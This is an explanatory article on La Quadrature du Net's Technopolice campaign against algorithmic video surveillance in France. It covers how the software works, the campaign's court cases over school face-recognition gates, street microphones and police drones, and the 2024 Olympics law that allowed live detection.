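# Technopolice: La Quadrature du Net's campaign against algorithmic video surveillance

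## The launch in 2019: the technology, the case for a ban and the campaign's methods

Technopolice is a French campaign against police surveillance technology in towns. Its main target is *algorithmic video surveillance*, software that analyses camera images to detect, classify or find people, objects or events (supporters call it "algorithmic video protection"). The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net launched the campaign in September 2019 with allied groups, including the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's human rights league. The campaigners document who buys this software and what it does, take towns and ministries to court, and want a complete ban on its use by the police.

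Activists founded La Quadrature du Net in 2008, and for years it dealt mostly with the internet. From 2015 it also fought anti-terrorism and intelligence laws. Félix Tréguer, a political scientist and member since 2009, says members then noticed that online surveillance techniques were appearing in urban policing (interview in Lecoquierre and Tréguer, 2021, *Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l'ordre*). The association is small for this work. According to its annual report, *Bilan moral et d'activités 2025*, it ended 2025 with 18 members, nine employees and a deficit of about €50,000, and its donations were flat at €230,000 to €260,000 a year.

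Three public bodies recur in this account. The CNIL, France's data protection authority since 1978, advises, investigates, warns and fines. According to Lecoquierre and Tréguer, a 2004 reform took away its power to block new government surveillance programmes, leaving it with only an advisory opinion, and in 2018 the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) ended its power to authorise or refuse local systems. The Conseil d'État is the highest administrative court and also advises the government on bills. The Conseil constitutionnel rules on whether laws comply with the constitution.

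The campaigners also rely on the right of anyone in France to request administrative documents such as contracts, minutes and user manuals. If an authority refuses or doesn't reply, the applicant can turn to a commission known as CADA, and then to a court.

### From a camera image to an alert

A camera delivers a grid of coloured pixels, and nothing in that grid carries the label "person". Engineers supply the labels through training: they feed a program many example images, and the program adjusts itself until it matches certain arrangements of pixels with words such as "human", "car" or "suitcase". In its brochure on the technology, La Quadrature du Net lists the components that vendors then combine. They fit together roughly like this:

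1. A detection algorithm isolates the separate elements in an image.
2. A classification algorithm labels each element, sometimes in detail ("human with a red shirt and blue pants").
3. A tracking algorithm follows each element from one image to the next.
4. A rule turns labels and tracks into an event. A person crosses a line that someone has drawn on the image, say, or stays too long in a small area ("loitering").

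In *live detection*, the software runs these steps on the live feed and alerts an operator in the town's control room, who decides what to do. In *archive search*, it runs them on recordings, and an officer queries the result. The campaigners give the example of a search for every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers who passed through a given area in the past 24 hours. The software retrieves the images whose labels match, so nobody has to watch every recording from every camera. It can also condense hours of video into a few minutes.

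*Facial recognition* software also reduces a face to a numerical signature and searches a database for similar signatures. Since 2012, French police have had a legal basis for using it after the event in criminal investigations, with the photographs in their criminal records file, the TAJ. La Quadrature du Net's *'Predictive' Policing in France* (2025) reports that the file contains around 10 million facial photographs and that police use the function more than 1,600 times a day.

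Re-identification falls between archive search and facial recognition. The software builds a signature from a person's clothing, height, silhouette, skin colour and accessories, and uses it to link images from different cameras. This traces the person's route through the town without identifying them by name.

The legal dispute starts with biometric data, which EU law specially protects and defines as data obtained by technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits that allow a person to be uniquely identified. Vendors say their products classify "objects" or "situations". La Quadrature du Net replies that software able to pick one person out of a crowd by gait or clothes performs biometric identification, even if it doesn't use the face. That seems right for re-identification. It is less obvious for an alert about an abandoned bag, even though the software has to scan everyone around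 the bag to produce it.

### Marseille and Nice

Late in 2017, members of the association read in the press about Marseille's "Big Data Observatory of Public Tranquillity". It was a *safe city* project, as the industry calls municipal schemes that combine cameras, sensors and data analysis for policing. Tréguer recalls that French media were then covering facial recognition in China and crime prediction in the United States but missing similar projects in France.

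La Quadrature du Net obtained the city's specification through a document request. It described a platform that would analyse past events, assess the current situation and anticipate future events, using data from the municipal police, hospitals, public transport and social media. For example, the platform would use tweets to assess the risk of "dangerous gatherings": "Who is organising? Who is the first to post?" The budget was €1.5 million, of which an EU regional fund and the local département each covered €600,000.

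The project that alarmed the founders never became what its specification promised. In 2019 the contractor, Engie Ineo, delivered a map of events, roadworks and police operations. An algorithm scored each upcoming event by what had happened near similar past events. The city left crime forecasting out of the pilot. Then the pandemic cancelled the events, and the municipal police largely stopped using the tool. In 2023 a new left-wing council presented a public version that shows residents where the markets are. Councillor Christophe Hugon called the previous council's planned uses mostly illegal and unrealistic, and said the city had abandoned them. La Quadrature du Net concedes that the platform, as it stands, raises fewer concerns than other predictive tools.

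In Nice, mayor Christian Estrosi made surveillance technology a signature policy. In early 2018 the city tested Reporty, a phone app that let residents send live video of incidents to the municipal police. The CNIL objected, as did a municipal police union, which argued that public security should not be delegated to private individuals. In February and March 2019 the city tested facial recognition on volunteers at its carnival.

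Slides that Technopolice presented in 2020 quote the town's safe city agreement with the defence company Thales. Its stated reasoning is that "galloping urbanisation" and growing threats, both natural (including climate change) and human, require the town to detect "weak signals" and manage risks in real time from a single command centre. Estrosi spoke of a "society of vigilance" on the Israeli model, in which artificial intelligence must play its full part.

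### The manifesto and the tools

The activists chose the name "Technopolice" as a play on *police* and *polis*, then discovered that the interior ministry already used the word for twice-yearly meetings between officials and industry. In May 2019 they were invited to the next meeting, on the "social acceptability" of facial recognition. They went, and Tréguer says the tense debate there gave them some very useful information about projects under way at the time.

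The manifesto, Technopolice's *Résister à la surveillance totale de nos villes et de nos vies* (2019), followed that same September. It lists trials of automated video analysis in Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris, and street microphones in Saint-Étienne. The signatories predict more discrimination, muzzled social movements and automated policing, at great expense and with great harm to the environment. The English version, Technopolice (2019), attributes the launch to "dozens" of organisations. Le Mauff's *A Panopticon for All*, a 2026 review of Tréguer's book on the subject, puts the number at about 30, including the Syndicat de la magistrature, a magistrates' union. The coalition aimed to document the technologies, identify the political issues they raise, and fight the infringements of liberty.

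The activists started with documentation because they saw secrecy as the main obstacle. They built a website, a public forum, a searchable database of documents and a secure channel for leaks. On "mapping tours", volunteers walk through a neighbourhood, note the position and model of each camera and enter them on a shared online map. Anyone can join the forum, where members share what they find and argue about strategy. In a thread called *Des études sur l'efficacité de la vidéosurveillance*, one user warned that the topic was politically risky, because arguing only about whether cameras work presupposes that the aims of video surveillance are valid and its means acceptable.

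Document requests have produced the best material, but slowly and unreliably. When the small town of Moirans refused to hand over the manual for its video analysis software, citing trade secrets, CADA sided with the association. The town released the manual only once the case was before a court. For the predictive policing study, La Quadrature du Net reports that "very few" requests succeeded. Fifteen requests concerned Smart Police, a product whose vendor claims more than 350 municipal forces as customers, and they yielded almost nothing on how towns use its predictive module.

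The activists think opposition works best through local groups, since the equipment differs from town to town. The annual report for 2025 lists established groups in Marseille, Montpellier, Brussels and the Paris area, and new ones in Grenoble, Brest, Lyon, Arles, Bordeaux and Forcalquier. Nationally, 15,248 people joined a complaint to the CNIL in September 2022 against the interior minister over cameras, facial recognition and police databases, according to La Quadrature du Net's *15248 people file a complaint against the Technopolice* (2022).

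The Belgian offshoot, Technopolice Belgium, also does research. Ferris and Lyall (2025) relied on it and Belgium's Ligue des droits humains for the Belgian part of *Technologies émergentes et injustice persistante*, a four-country study for the British organisation Statewatch. The national report, summarised in Statewatch's *Belgium*, found predictive policing initiatives in Antwerp, in the Brussels suburbs and on the coast, and called for a full ban.

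In 2025 La Quadrature du Net decided to make the local groups as autonomous as possible, and planned a joint weekend for early 2026 to start building an independent network. Its stated reason is that autonomous groups will spread more easily. The association's finances presumably also played a part, because it had lost a long-standing funder and its researcher on surveillance and AI had left.

### The case for a ban

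The manifesto ends with a call for "unyielding resistance" but does not explicitly demand a ban. La Quadrature du Net makes that demand in the brochure, calling for a ban on all algorithmic analysis of human activity for police purposes. The argument, which Tréguer develops at length in the book *Technopolice* (2024), has three premises: the software encodes police ideas of suspicious behaviour, it removes the limit that human labour sets on surveillance, and its use expands once a town has installed it.

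The evidence that the software encodes ideas of abnormal behaviour comes from product sheets and contracts. Evitech's Jaguar software treats frequent stops, groups, movement against the flow and unusual speed as suspicious. A contract in Vannes calls for the detection of people "walking, running, standing, sitting, bending down, crouching". Rules against loitering, lying down or gathering in front of a building will mostly catch homeless people, sex workers and young people with nowhere else to meet. Someone has to decide what counts as abnormal, and that choice will almost certainly affect some people more than others. But product sheets show only what the software can flag, and the brochure offers no French data on what officers do with the flags.

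Supporters answer that a human always makes the final decision. The campaigners reply that people tend to trust a machine's output too much, which is known as automation bias. Tréguer's book gives an example, which Le Mauff retells. The police arrested a young Roma woman for shoplifting, and facial recognition software found a "69% similarity" with another woman, who was under an order to leave the country. The two did not look alike, but the arrested woman still received a deportation order. The case shows that a human reviewer can fail to correct even a weak match, though not how often this happens.

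France had at least 90,000 police and municipal cameras on public roads at the start of 2023, and nobody watches most of what they film. The campaigners see this as a protection. Following one person across a town used to take several officers many hours, so the police had to choose whom to follow, but with archive search they hardly need to. Tréguer's favourite example is that if facial recognition had been in large-scale use in the early 1940s, members of the French Resistance would not have lasted three weeks in hiding.

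The case for a ban depends on the claim about expansion, since safeguards are of little use if they never last. Without that claim, a legislator worried about encoding could prohibit the loitering rule and allow the fire alarm, and one worried about cheap surveillance could require a judge's approval for each archive search.

### "We don't have 4,500 operators"

The supporters' main argument, like the campaigners', starts from the fact that there are more cameras than operators to watch them. "We have 4,500 cameras but we don't have 4,500 operators," Estrosi said, arguing that the town needs a signal to know where something is happening. Marseille gave the same reason in its 2018 contract documents, and so does the video surveillance industry's association. The argument has some merit, as *Évaluation pour la ville de Rennes* (Heilmann, 2017) found that camera operators' work was monotonous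 and bored them.

However, the argument shows only that live cameras achieve little without software. To judge whether they would achieve much with it, we would need to know whether cameras prevent or solve crime when someone does look at the images, and the French evidence on that is poor.

The most favourable figures come from an official comparison on Vie publique, the government's information site. Between 2000 and 2008, the main crime measure fell by 13.5% in 49 police districts with cameras and by 6.9% in towns without them. On another measure, crime rose in both groups, by 24.1% with cameras and by 40.5% without. But the cameras were not assigned at random, and the towns that bought them may also have hired more officers or started with more room to improve.

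Heilmann found less benefit in Rennes, where cameras gave minor help in solving cases and had a weak preventive effect. In 2020 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found "no overall correlation" between cameras and either street crime or the share of cases solved. Campaigners quote this passage in their forum thread on effectiveness. The brochure goes too far in concluding from it that cameras are "ineffective and useless". The auditors were describing a sample of towns, and cameras could help in some places while other factors hide the effect.

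The sociologist Laurent Mucchielli estimated from local inquiries that video images played an important role in 3% of investigations into ordinary offences. In a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural areas, credited video with 9,308 solved offences, or 9.13% of those solved. The two figures need not conflict, because Mucchielli counts all investigations and the gendarmerie counts only successful ones. If police solved one case in three, 9% of solved cases would be 3% of all cases. The justice ministry said in another published answer that it had no statistics on the question.

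Public spending on cameras has continued regardless. The state set up a crime prevention fund in 2007, and two thirds of its money went to camera installations between 2010 and 2012. In 2023, €30 million went to video surveillance projects. Marseille's latest 500 cameras cost more than €46 million, three times the original estimate. In June 2026, the Senate's finance committee was still recommending an evaluation of this funding's effect on solving and preventing crime, according to the Senate's summary of Blatrix Contat (2026), *Rapport d'information sur le financement du déploiement de la vidéoprotection*. These figures all concern cameras and don't measure what the software adds, which France first examined officially in the Olympics experiment.

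### Does surveillance always expand?

The history of cameras supports the campaigners' claim that surveillance tends to expand. A few mayors began installing cameras in 1993, parliament created a legal framework in 1995, and national funding followed in 2007. Early public fears faded over the same period. The use of facial recognition has also expanded. The law reserves it for criminal investigations, but La Quadrature du Net cites evidence that officers also use it during ordinary identity checks. The technology makes expansion easy because the algorithms that detect an object in the road also detect a person asleep on the pavement. Vendors sell many functions in one package, and the widely used BriefCam software includes facial recognition. Parliament has also since extended the Olympics experiment.

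Predictive policing systems rank areas by expected crime so that the police can decide where to patrol. The main finding of La Quadrature du Net's report is that French forces have tested and used these systems for years in near-total secrecy, with biased data and dubious theories of crime. The association most fears a feedback loop, in which officers patrol a poor neighbourhood heavily and so record more offences there, and the software then rates the area as higher risk and sends more patrols. The CNIL made a similar point in 2017, when it called such systems formidable reproducers of bias. PAVED, the gendarmerie's tool for predicting burglaries and car thefts, uses 15 socio-demographic variables, and its inputs include income, nationality and immigration data. However, the only direct French evidence for the loop is one interviewee's observation, and the association acknowledges that the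 loop needs more research.

Yet most of these systems were scaled back or abandoned. The state dropped PredVol, a car theft predictor with over 600 variables, by 2018. The gendarmerie shelved PAVED in 2019, just before a national roll-out, despite some sign of success. Two economists compared the 11 trial areas with the rest of the country and estimated 68 to 114 fewer vehicle thefts per area per year, though they found no significant change in burglaries. Together with the Marseille Observatory, these cases suggest that such tools have a strong tendency to expand when they are cheap and useful to the police, but don't always do so. La Quadrature du Net fairly warns that PAVED could return, but that is a weaker premise than the claim that such systems always expand.

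Tréguer's book concludes, more boldly, that the technopolice is "tending towards totalitarianism". Le Mauff, otherwise sympathetic, finds this somewhat paradoxical. The book also describes a state that hands expertise to companies, loosens its own rules and treats surveillance as an export industry, which sounds more like a state giving up power than one seizing all of it. Le Mauff prefers the term "authoritarian liberalism", meaning a state that keeps order in the service of private interests. Cédric O, then the minister for digital affairs, lent this view some support when he argued that France needed to experiment with facial recognition "so that our industries can progress". If industrial interests are driving the surveillance, subsidies and public contracts may be as good a target for the campaigners as the software itself.

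## Court cases over school gates, microphones and drones, 2019–2024

### The school gates

La Quadrature du Net's first case of this kind, over facial recognition gates at schools, began seven months before the Technopolice launch. On 14 December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur launched a trial of the gates at two high schools, Ampère in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. The American company Cisco was to cover the whole cost, according to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH, 2020). The gates would recognise enrolled pupils, and a second function would track the movements of pupils and visitors. A parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale mentions about a hundred volunteers and a plan to extend the system to all the region's high schools.

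In February 2019 La Quadrature du Net and the LDH took the region to court, together with a parents' federation and a local education union. The CNIL came out against the gates that October. According to AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019), it reasoned that most of the pupils were minors and that the gates were "neither necessary nor proportionate" when the only aim was smoother and safer entry. After that, the planned test of the gates never went ahead. On social media and in the local paper, the region's president, Renaud Muselier, and Nice's mayor, Christian Estrosi, criticised the CNIL in terms that included "dusty" and "a century" behind. *La reconnaissance faciale, ce sont les hommes du XIXème siècle*, a hostile press review on the campaign's forum, collects their remarks.

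On 27 February 2020 the Marseille administrative court (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020) annulled the decision to launch the trial, finding that the region had no power to make it. French law puts regions in charge of catering, accommodation and maintenance in high schools but leaves the supervision of pupils to head teachers. The region had started the trial itself instead of just supplying equipment.

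The court also ruled on the biometric data, although it did not have to. EU law forbids using such data to identify people unless an exception applies. The region relied on consent, which has to be free and informed, and planned to have pupils, or the parents of minors, sign a form. The court considered this insufficient because pupils are under the authority of the people who run the school. A pupil may not feel able to refuse a form from the head teacher. The judges held only that a signature alone doesn't guarantee free consent, not that pupils can never give it. The region also could not rely on the exception for important public interests, because it had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate.

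The claimants' lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, called this, to his knowledge, the first French judgment on facial recognition in public space, according to AFP's *La justice interdit la reconnaissance faciale dans des lycées* (2020). The court refused to examine one part of the claim, on the region's approval of the agreements with Cisco, because outsiders have to challenge a public contract in a separate kind of lawsuit. The same rule caused the campaigners far more trouble in Marseille.

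### Trials or a ban

While the school case was pending, interior minister Christophe Castaner, like Cédric O, took an interest in facial recognition, and in June 2019 he called for a public debate on it. That September, Colonel Dominique Schoenher of the gendarmerie argued for trials in *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôles préventifs sur la voie publique, l'enjeu de l'acceptabilité*, a note for the force's research centre, CREOGN. The note gives only the author's own views.

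Colonel Schoenher accepted many of the campaigners' fears, including the end of anonymity in public and the possibility that an authoritarian government would use the technology against dissidents. But Schoenher argued that the technology "cannot be uninvented", and that only trials, with independent evaluation and published results, would reveal its biases and benefits. Trials would also help French companies develop their own products. Schoenher cited a 2017 poll in which 85% of respondents supported facial recognition to spot people on a security watchlist at major events, and added that support was this high only for a serious risk limited in time and place. These arguments are reasonable enough, but Schoenher also called the 2023 Rugby World Cup and the 2024 Olympics remarkable opportunities to convince the public of the technology's value, which is a different aim from testing whether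 it is useful.

On 19 December 2019 opponents replied with a joint letter, *Ban Security and Surveillance Facial Recognition* (2019), which asked Parliament and the government to ban all use of facial recognition for security and surveillance "now and in the future". The 124 signatories (IAPP, *124 groups sign letter for French facial-recognition ban*) included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the magistrates' union and the Communist Party. They rejected case-by-case evaluation, arguing that facial recognition for surveillance is disproportionate by nature and that any authority in charge would inevitably lose track of new applications.

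The CNIL examined the school gates and objected to them, which counts against this last claim. Marseille's cameras support it. In its later lawsuit, La Quadrature du Net (2023) quoted a press report that the CNIL had never heard of the city's video analysis project.

### Marseille: too early, then too late

Marseille had signed the contract for this project with SNEF, a local engineering company, in November 2018. In *La Ville de Marseille développe la vidéosurveillance intelligente malgré son moratoire*, the journalist Clair Rivière (2022) lists some of the events the software was meant to flag: a vehicle in a pedestrian area, someone writing graffiti, dumped rubbish, a crowd forming in a square. It was also meant to search recordings. The city then had nearly 1,500 cameras and, on average, three officers watching them.

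La Quadrature du Net and the LDH went to court in January 2020. An administrative judge can suspend only an existing decision, and the associations had inferred that there was one from newspaper articles and parts of the contract. On 7 February the Tribunal administratif de Marseille rejected their first urgent application as inadmissible. They filed a second application three days later, which the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020) rejected on 11 March. The judge saw no sign of any decision apart from the one to sign the contract, which outsiders could not challenge in this way, and no evidence that the system would identify people biometrically. The associations had to pay the city €1,500.

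A left-wing coalition that had promised a moratorium on video surveillance then won the city election. In August 2020 La Quadrature du Net asked the new council to terminate the contract, got no answer, and in December asked the court to end it. The council said publicly that the project was on hold, but a year into the moratorium its lawyer told the court that tests were under way with about fifty new cameras. When Rivière asked about the contradiction, the press office replied that no such tool had gone into production.

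The city argued that the software merely improved the existing cameras, served a public interest and processed no biometric data. On 2 June 2023 the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2023) rejected the suit without ruling on these claims. Someone who is not party to a public contract can ask a court to end it on only a few grounds, and the most promising one here was that continuing the contract would be manifestly contrary to the general interest. The judges held that it would not be, because the test cameras had no link to the main network, the system deleted their footage within ten days, and the project was still very far from covering the city. They reached this result "even supposing" that the planned data processing was excessive, so they did not decide whether the software was lawful. They did rule that the city had not handed police work to a private company, since municipal operators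 would still watch the images and the software would not judge whether anyone had committed an offence.

The association appealed in August 2023. According to La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report* (2026), the appeal failed because the contract expired before the court could rule.

In 2020 the claimants could point only to a contract, in 2023 the contract had not yet had enough effect, and by the end it no longer existed. In *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2022) had warned that authorities could use such contracts to escape review if associations could not challenge them. The court left open whether the association had standing, but its decision had much the same effect as ruling that it did not.

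### Microphones in Saint-Étienne and Orléans

The campaign's manifesto had mentioned street microphones in Saint-Étienne, which were meant to alert the police to sounds such as screams or breaking glass. In October 2019 the CNIL warned the city that the plan would break data protection law, and the city gave it up.

Orléans made an agreement with the company Sensivic for similar sensors and coupled them with its street cameras. La Quadrature du Net sued in December 2021 and again had to defend its right to challenge a contract. In one brief, La Quadrature du Net (2024) cited a Nantes appeal court ruling that had allowed associations protecting aquatic environments to contest agreements for offshore wind farms. In September 2023 the CNIL concluded that algorithmic sound surveillance coupled with video surveillance was illegal. The Orléans administrative court reached the same conclusion in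 July 2024 and overturned the agreement, according to La Quadrature du Net's *2024 Activity Report*, which calls this the first victory of its kind and a warning to other towns.

France's internal security code lets public authorities record images of public roads for eleven listed purposes, from traffic control to the prevention of terrorism, but this doesn't cover sound recorded by microphones. A new law could easily close this gap, as the campaigners had already learned from their experience with drones.

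### Drones, from the first order to the decree

In spring 2020 the Paris police used drones to enforce the pandemic restrictions. La Quadrature du Net and the LDH lost before the Paris administrative court and appealed to the Conseil d'État. According to Etienne Wery's *L'État condamné à cesser de surveiller Paris par drones* (2020), the police said they were only looking for illegal gatherings, with drones that flew at 80 to 100 metres, filmed at a wide angle and carried no memory card. The judge noted that the drones had an optical zoom, could fly lower, and had no device to prevent the police from identifying people. The judge therefore found that filming with them involved processing personal data, and that the state had not followed the rules for doing so.

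In May 2020 the judge ordered the state to stop using the drones immediately. It could resume if the government issued an order or decree after consulting the CNIL, or if it equipped the drones so that nobody could identify the people filmed.

The police first tried the technical solution, adding software that blurs people in the images, and went on filming demonstrations. In December 2020 the Conseil d'État stopped this as well, because the drones still captured clear images before the software blurred them.

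By then, members of the governing majority had put an article authorising police drones into their broad policing bill, Sécurité globale. On 20 May 2021 the Conseil constitutionnel struck down seven articles of the law, including the one on drones. It objected that the police could use drones for almost any purpose, including policing petty offences, with too few limits, but did not rule out police drones as such.

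The government tried again, and less than four months later the Assemblée nationale was examining a new bill with a new drone article, according to *État d'urgence, 10 ans après*, a chronology by the Observatoire des Libertés et du Numérique, a coalition that includes La Quadrature du Net. The bill became law on 24 January 2022, and a decree in April 2023 put it into practice. The LDH and another association, Adelico, challenged the decree with La Quadrature du Net's support, but the Conseil d'État dismissed the challenge in December 2024. A separate case about drones in the Paris region was still waiting for a hearing at the end of 2025.

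### Does winning just invite a new law?

The campaigners arguably helped to legalise police drones. In May 2020 they persuaded a judge that the state had no legal basis for using them. By 2023 the state had one, which the Conseil d'État then upheld.

Mask detection is another example. In 2020 Cannes and the Paris metro tested cameras with software that counts people wearing masks. The CNIL objected that passers-by had no practical way to opt out, and the metro operator ended its test. In March 2021 the government authorised such counting on public transport by decree. The Olympics law later gave a similar authorisation for live detection. The CNIL itself partly encourages this move from objection to authorisation. In guidance on such software, the CNIL (2024) wrote that a town may not use it on street cameras, even to detect dumped rubbish, unless a legal text allows it, and that only a specific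 law, passed after a democratic debate, could possibly make such uses legitimate.

The campaigners reply, in part, that the state keeps extending its powers whether or not anyone sues. The Observatoire des Libertés et du Numérique describes a "ratchet effect", in which exceptional events justify exceptional measures that nobody later withdraws. This may well be true, but it's an awkward defence of litigation, because if the effect is that strong, court victories do little more than delay new powers.

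Their better answer is that the absence of a law is only one of their arguments. When it filed the 2022 complaint, La Quadrature du Net said that surveillance is legal only if it is absolutely necessary and proportionate to the offence it is meant to prevent. A new statute doesn't remove that test. In the school gates case, Parliament could give regions the power to supervise pupils, but it would still have to explain why badges aren't enough, because the rule on biometric data comes from EU law. The first drone order, by contrast, required only a decree or a technical fix.

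The claimants don't choose which of their arguments a court will accept. They also argued disproportionality in Marseille, but the judges avoided ruling on it.

The delay and the conditions placed on drone flights also have some value. Almost three years passed between the first drone order and the decree. Under the 2022 law, a prefect must authorise flights for a limited area and period, and the Conseil constitutionnel removed municipal police forces from the law's scope. If nobody had sued, the Paris police would presumably have kept flying drones with no specific rules at all. The objection seems correct about how the drone dispute ended, but it is a reason to argue proportionality harder rather than to stay out of court.

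### The complaint of 15,248 people

The 2022 collective complaint did make that argument, against the whole system instead of one town's contract. According to its text, La Quadrature du Net collected mandates on the Technopolice website from 24 May to 24 September and filed the complaint on the last day. The group asked the CNIL to end the mass of street cameras, the software that analyses their images, police facial recognition and two enormous databases, and to sanction the interior minister.

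In the part on cameras, the association argued that the minister should answer for equipment that towns buy, because the state subsidises the cameras, encourages towns to add software, and authorises each installation through its prefects. It added that the prefects' orders never describe how the cameras would serve the purposes the law allows. If that is right, nobody has shown that the cameras are necessary, and they are illegal even though a law on video surveillance exists.

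A second part challenged the TAJ, the criminal records file that police use for facial recognition. It has about 20 million entries, which cover victims and witnesses as well as suspects, and the association alleged that many contain errors or have been kept past the legal time limit. The third part concerned the TES, the passport and identity card database, which holds a photograph of almost everyone in France. The association argued that the state could store the data on the chip that identity cards now carry and would not need a central file.

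Three years later the CNIL was still examining the complaint about the TES, and the campaigners sent it new evidence. La Quadrature du Net's *Observations complémentaires* (2025) describes the records of a police investigation into a suspect who had refused to be fingerprinted or photographed in custody. Officers obtained the passport fingerprints of someone whose name the suspect had apparently given. They then copied five names from a letterbox, requested the identity card files of three of them, and compared a photograph from one file with video from the custody area. They concluded that both showed the same person.

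The decree on the TES allows its use for issuing documents and for fighting forgery and identity theft, but not for identifying suspects. The police can point to the code of criminal procedure, which lets them demand records from public bodies. The association answers that the state may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Its activity report for 2025 mentions no CNIL decision on this or on the rest of the complaint.

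## The Olympics law and its extensions, 2022–2026

### From the CNIL's position to a bill

The government legalised police drones after losing in court. With live detection, it did not wait to lose.

In 2022 the CNIL set out its position on "augmented" cameras, its term for cameras with software that analyses video live. It held that only Parliament could let public authorities use such software to police the streets, and it kept to this view in its later guidance.

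The campaigners, who wanted a ban, also rejected the CNIL's distinction between live detection and archive search. Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a briefing for members of parliament, argues that the distinction makes no technical sense, because the settings that pick out a "suspicious event" for an operator also pick out a "suspect" in recordings. The software may work the same way in both cases, but archive search can reconstruct a person's whole day, while a live alert covers one moment. Parliament kept the distinction, and the Olympics law covers only live detection.

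The government put live detection into article 7 of its bill for the 2024 Paris Games, and the article became article 10 of the final law. The Conseil d'État advised in favour in December 2022 and suggested many of the safeguards, according to its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026).

In a briefing dated 21 January 2023, the campaigners asked Parliament to reject the article. The briefing draws on research describing the Olympics as an accelerator of security policy, because governments can use a festive, exceptional moment to pass measures they could not pass in normal times. Its best example is Japan, which adopted an "anti-conspiracy" law before the Tokyo Games after governments there had tried three times to pass something similar. The briefing also objects that developers need millions of hours of footage of people to train the software, while data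 protection law requires them to collect as little data as possible.

Above all, the campaigners believed that the experiment would become permanent. They wrote that it was "perfectly clear" that the state would not give up the software after 2025. They cited two measures that had also started as temporary, the "black boxes" (algorithms that intelligence services use to scan communications data) and the powers of the state of emergency.

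### What article 10 allowed

Article 10 let software analyse images from existing public cameras and from drones until 31 March 2025. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) sets out its conditions. The authorities could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances left them particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A risk to property alone was not enough. The events did not need to be related to the Olympics. The software could cover the venue, its surroundings, and the public transport and roads serving it.

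A decree of 28 August 2023 listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

Loitering, one of the campaigners' main examples, is not on the list.

For each use, the prefect (the state's representative in a département) or the Paris police prefect had to issue a reasoned decision naming the event, the area and the duration. An authorisation lasted at most a month but could be renewed. Opponents could ask a judge for an urgent suspension. The software could only flag the listed events. Its alerts went to the police, the gendarmerie, the fire service, municipal police forces or the security staff of the rail company SNCF and the Paris transport operator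 RATP. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual.

The law also prohibited facial recognition, biometric identification, any use of biometric data and any automated link with other databases of personal data.

### Does detecting behaviour require biometric data?

The campaigners argued that the software could not work without the biometric data that the law prohibited. In March 2023 La Quadrature du Net declared that France was the first country in Europe to legalise biometric surveillance, and international NGOs opposed the article in an open letter. The government's answer was the law's distinction between detecting an event and identifying a person.

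Technopolice's briefing divides the EU definition of biometric data into three conditions: technical processing, a bodily or behavioural characteristic, and the purpose of uniquely identifying a person. Detecting fires or abandoned bags does not involve a bodily characteristic. Detecting a person walking against the flow is a harder case, because the software has to track that person from image to image, which plausibly meets the first two conditions.

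The dispute is therefore about the third. If "identify" means telling one person apart from everyone else in view, the software does it whenever it tracks a pedestrian. If it means recognising the same person later or on another camera, the software can raise this alert without identifying anyone. The wording of article 10 somewhat supports the campaigners, because it covers characteristics that "allow or confirm" unique identification, and data can allow identification even if nobody uses it for that. Still, it would be strange to call a rough track of a moving shape an identification when the software discards it after a few seconds.

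### The ruling of 17 May 2023

Left-wing and Green deputies referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel in April 2023. They argued that the experiment would last more than six months beyond the Games, that Parliament had left the government to define the events to be detected, and that detecting some of them would necessarily involve biometric data. The Observatoire des Libertés et du Numérique (OLN, 2023) sent a separate submission against article 10.

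The Conseil constitutionnel accepted that the software doesn't change how cameras collect images, but agreed with the campaigners that systematic automated analysis can considerably increase the amount and precision of the information the authorities extract from those images. The city of Marseille, by contrast, had argued that such software merely improved its existing cameras. The Conseil therefore found that the law needed special safeguards to protect privacy.

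It then found the safeguards sufficient, with one reservation. Under article 10, a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer hold, but the judges held that the prefect must then end it immediately.

The Conseil constitutionnel did not settle the biometric question. It noted that the law prohibited the use of biometric data and left the government to make sure, when it chose the events to be detected, that software could detect them without such data. The Conseil thus assumed that such events exist, which the deputies had denied. It could not have tested the article against the EU definition of biometric data, because it does not examine whether laws comply with treaties, a rule it restated elsewhere in the same decision. Opponents who wanted an answer would have to challenge the decree or a prefect's authorisation before an administrative court.

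The decision also required Parliament, before making the system permanent, to act on the findings of the experiment's evaluation and to weigh the intrusion into privacy against the software's effectiveness in preventing harm. The Conseil constitutionnel could then examine the system again.

### The experiment and its evaluation

The companies that won the contracts included Wintics and Videtics, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The events it lists include the NRJ Music Awards, Paris Saint-Germain football matches and Taylor Swift's Paris concerts in May 2024, where the RATP used the software. The association takes these as proof that the authorities interpret the risk of terrorism or serious harm very broadly. The Swift concerts are a poor example, because three months later the Austrian authorities foiled a plot to attack her shows in Vienna.

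The independent Vigouroux committee delivered its evaluation in January 2025. Both sides have quoted it selectively. La Quadrature du Net says the committee criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale who wanted to prolong the experiment wrote in an amendment that the evaluation had "demonstrated" the tools' operational relevance.

The Conseil d'État describes the committee's verdict as mixed. The committee found the alerts of no practical use for some event types but saw real added value for others. It also found that the system, under its strict legal conditions, had not infringed any civil liberty in its design or its use. This is a significant finding against the campaigners, but it concerns a tightly regulated trial and doesn't show whether the conditions will stay strict.

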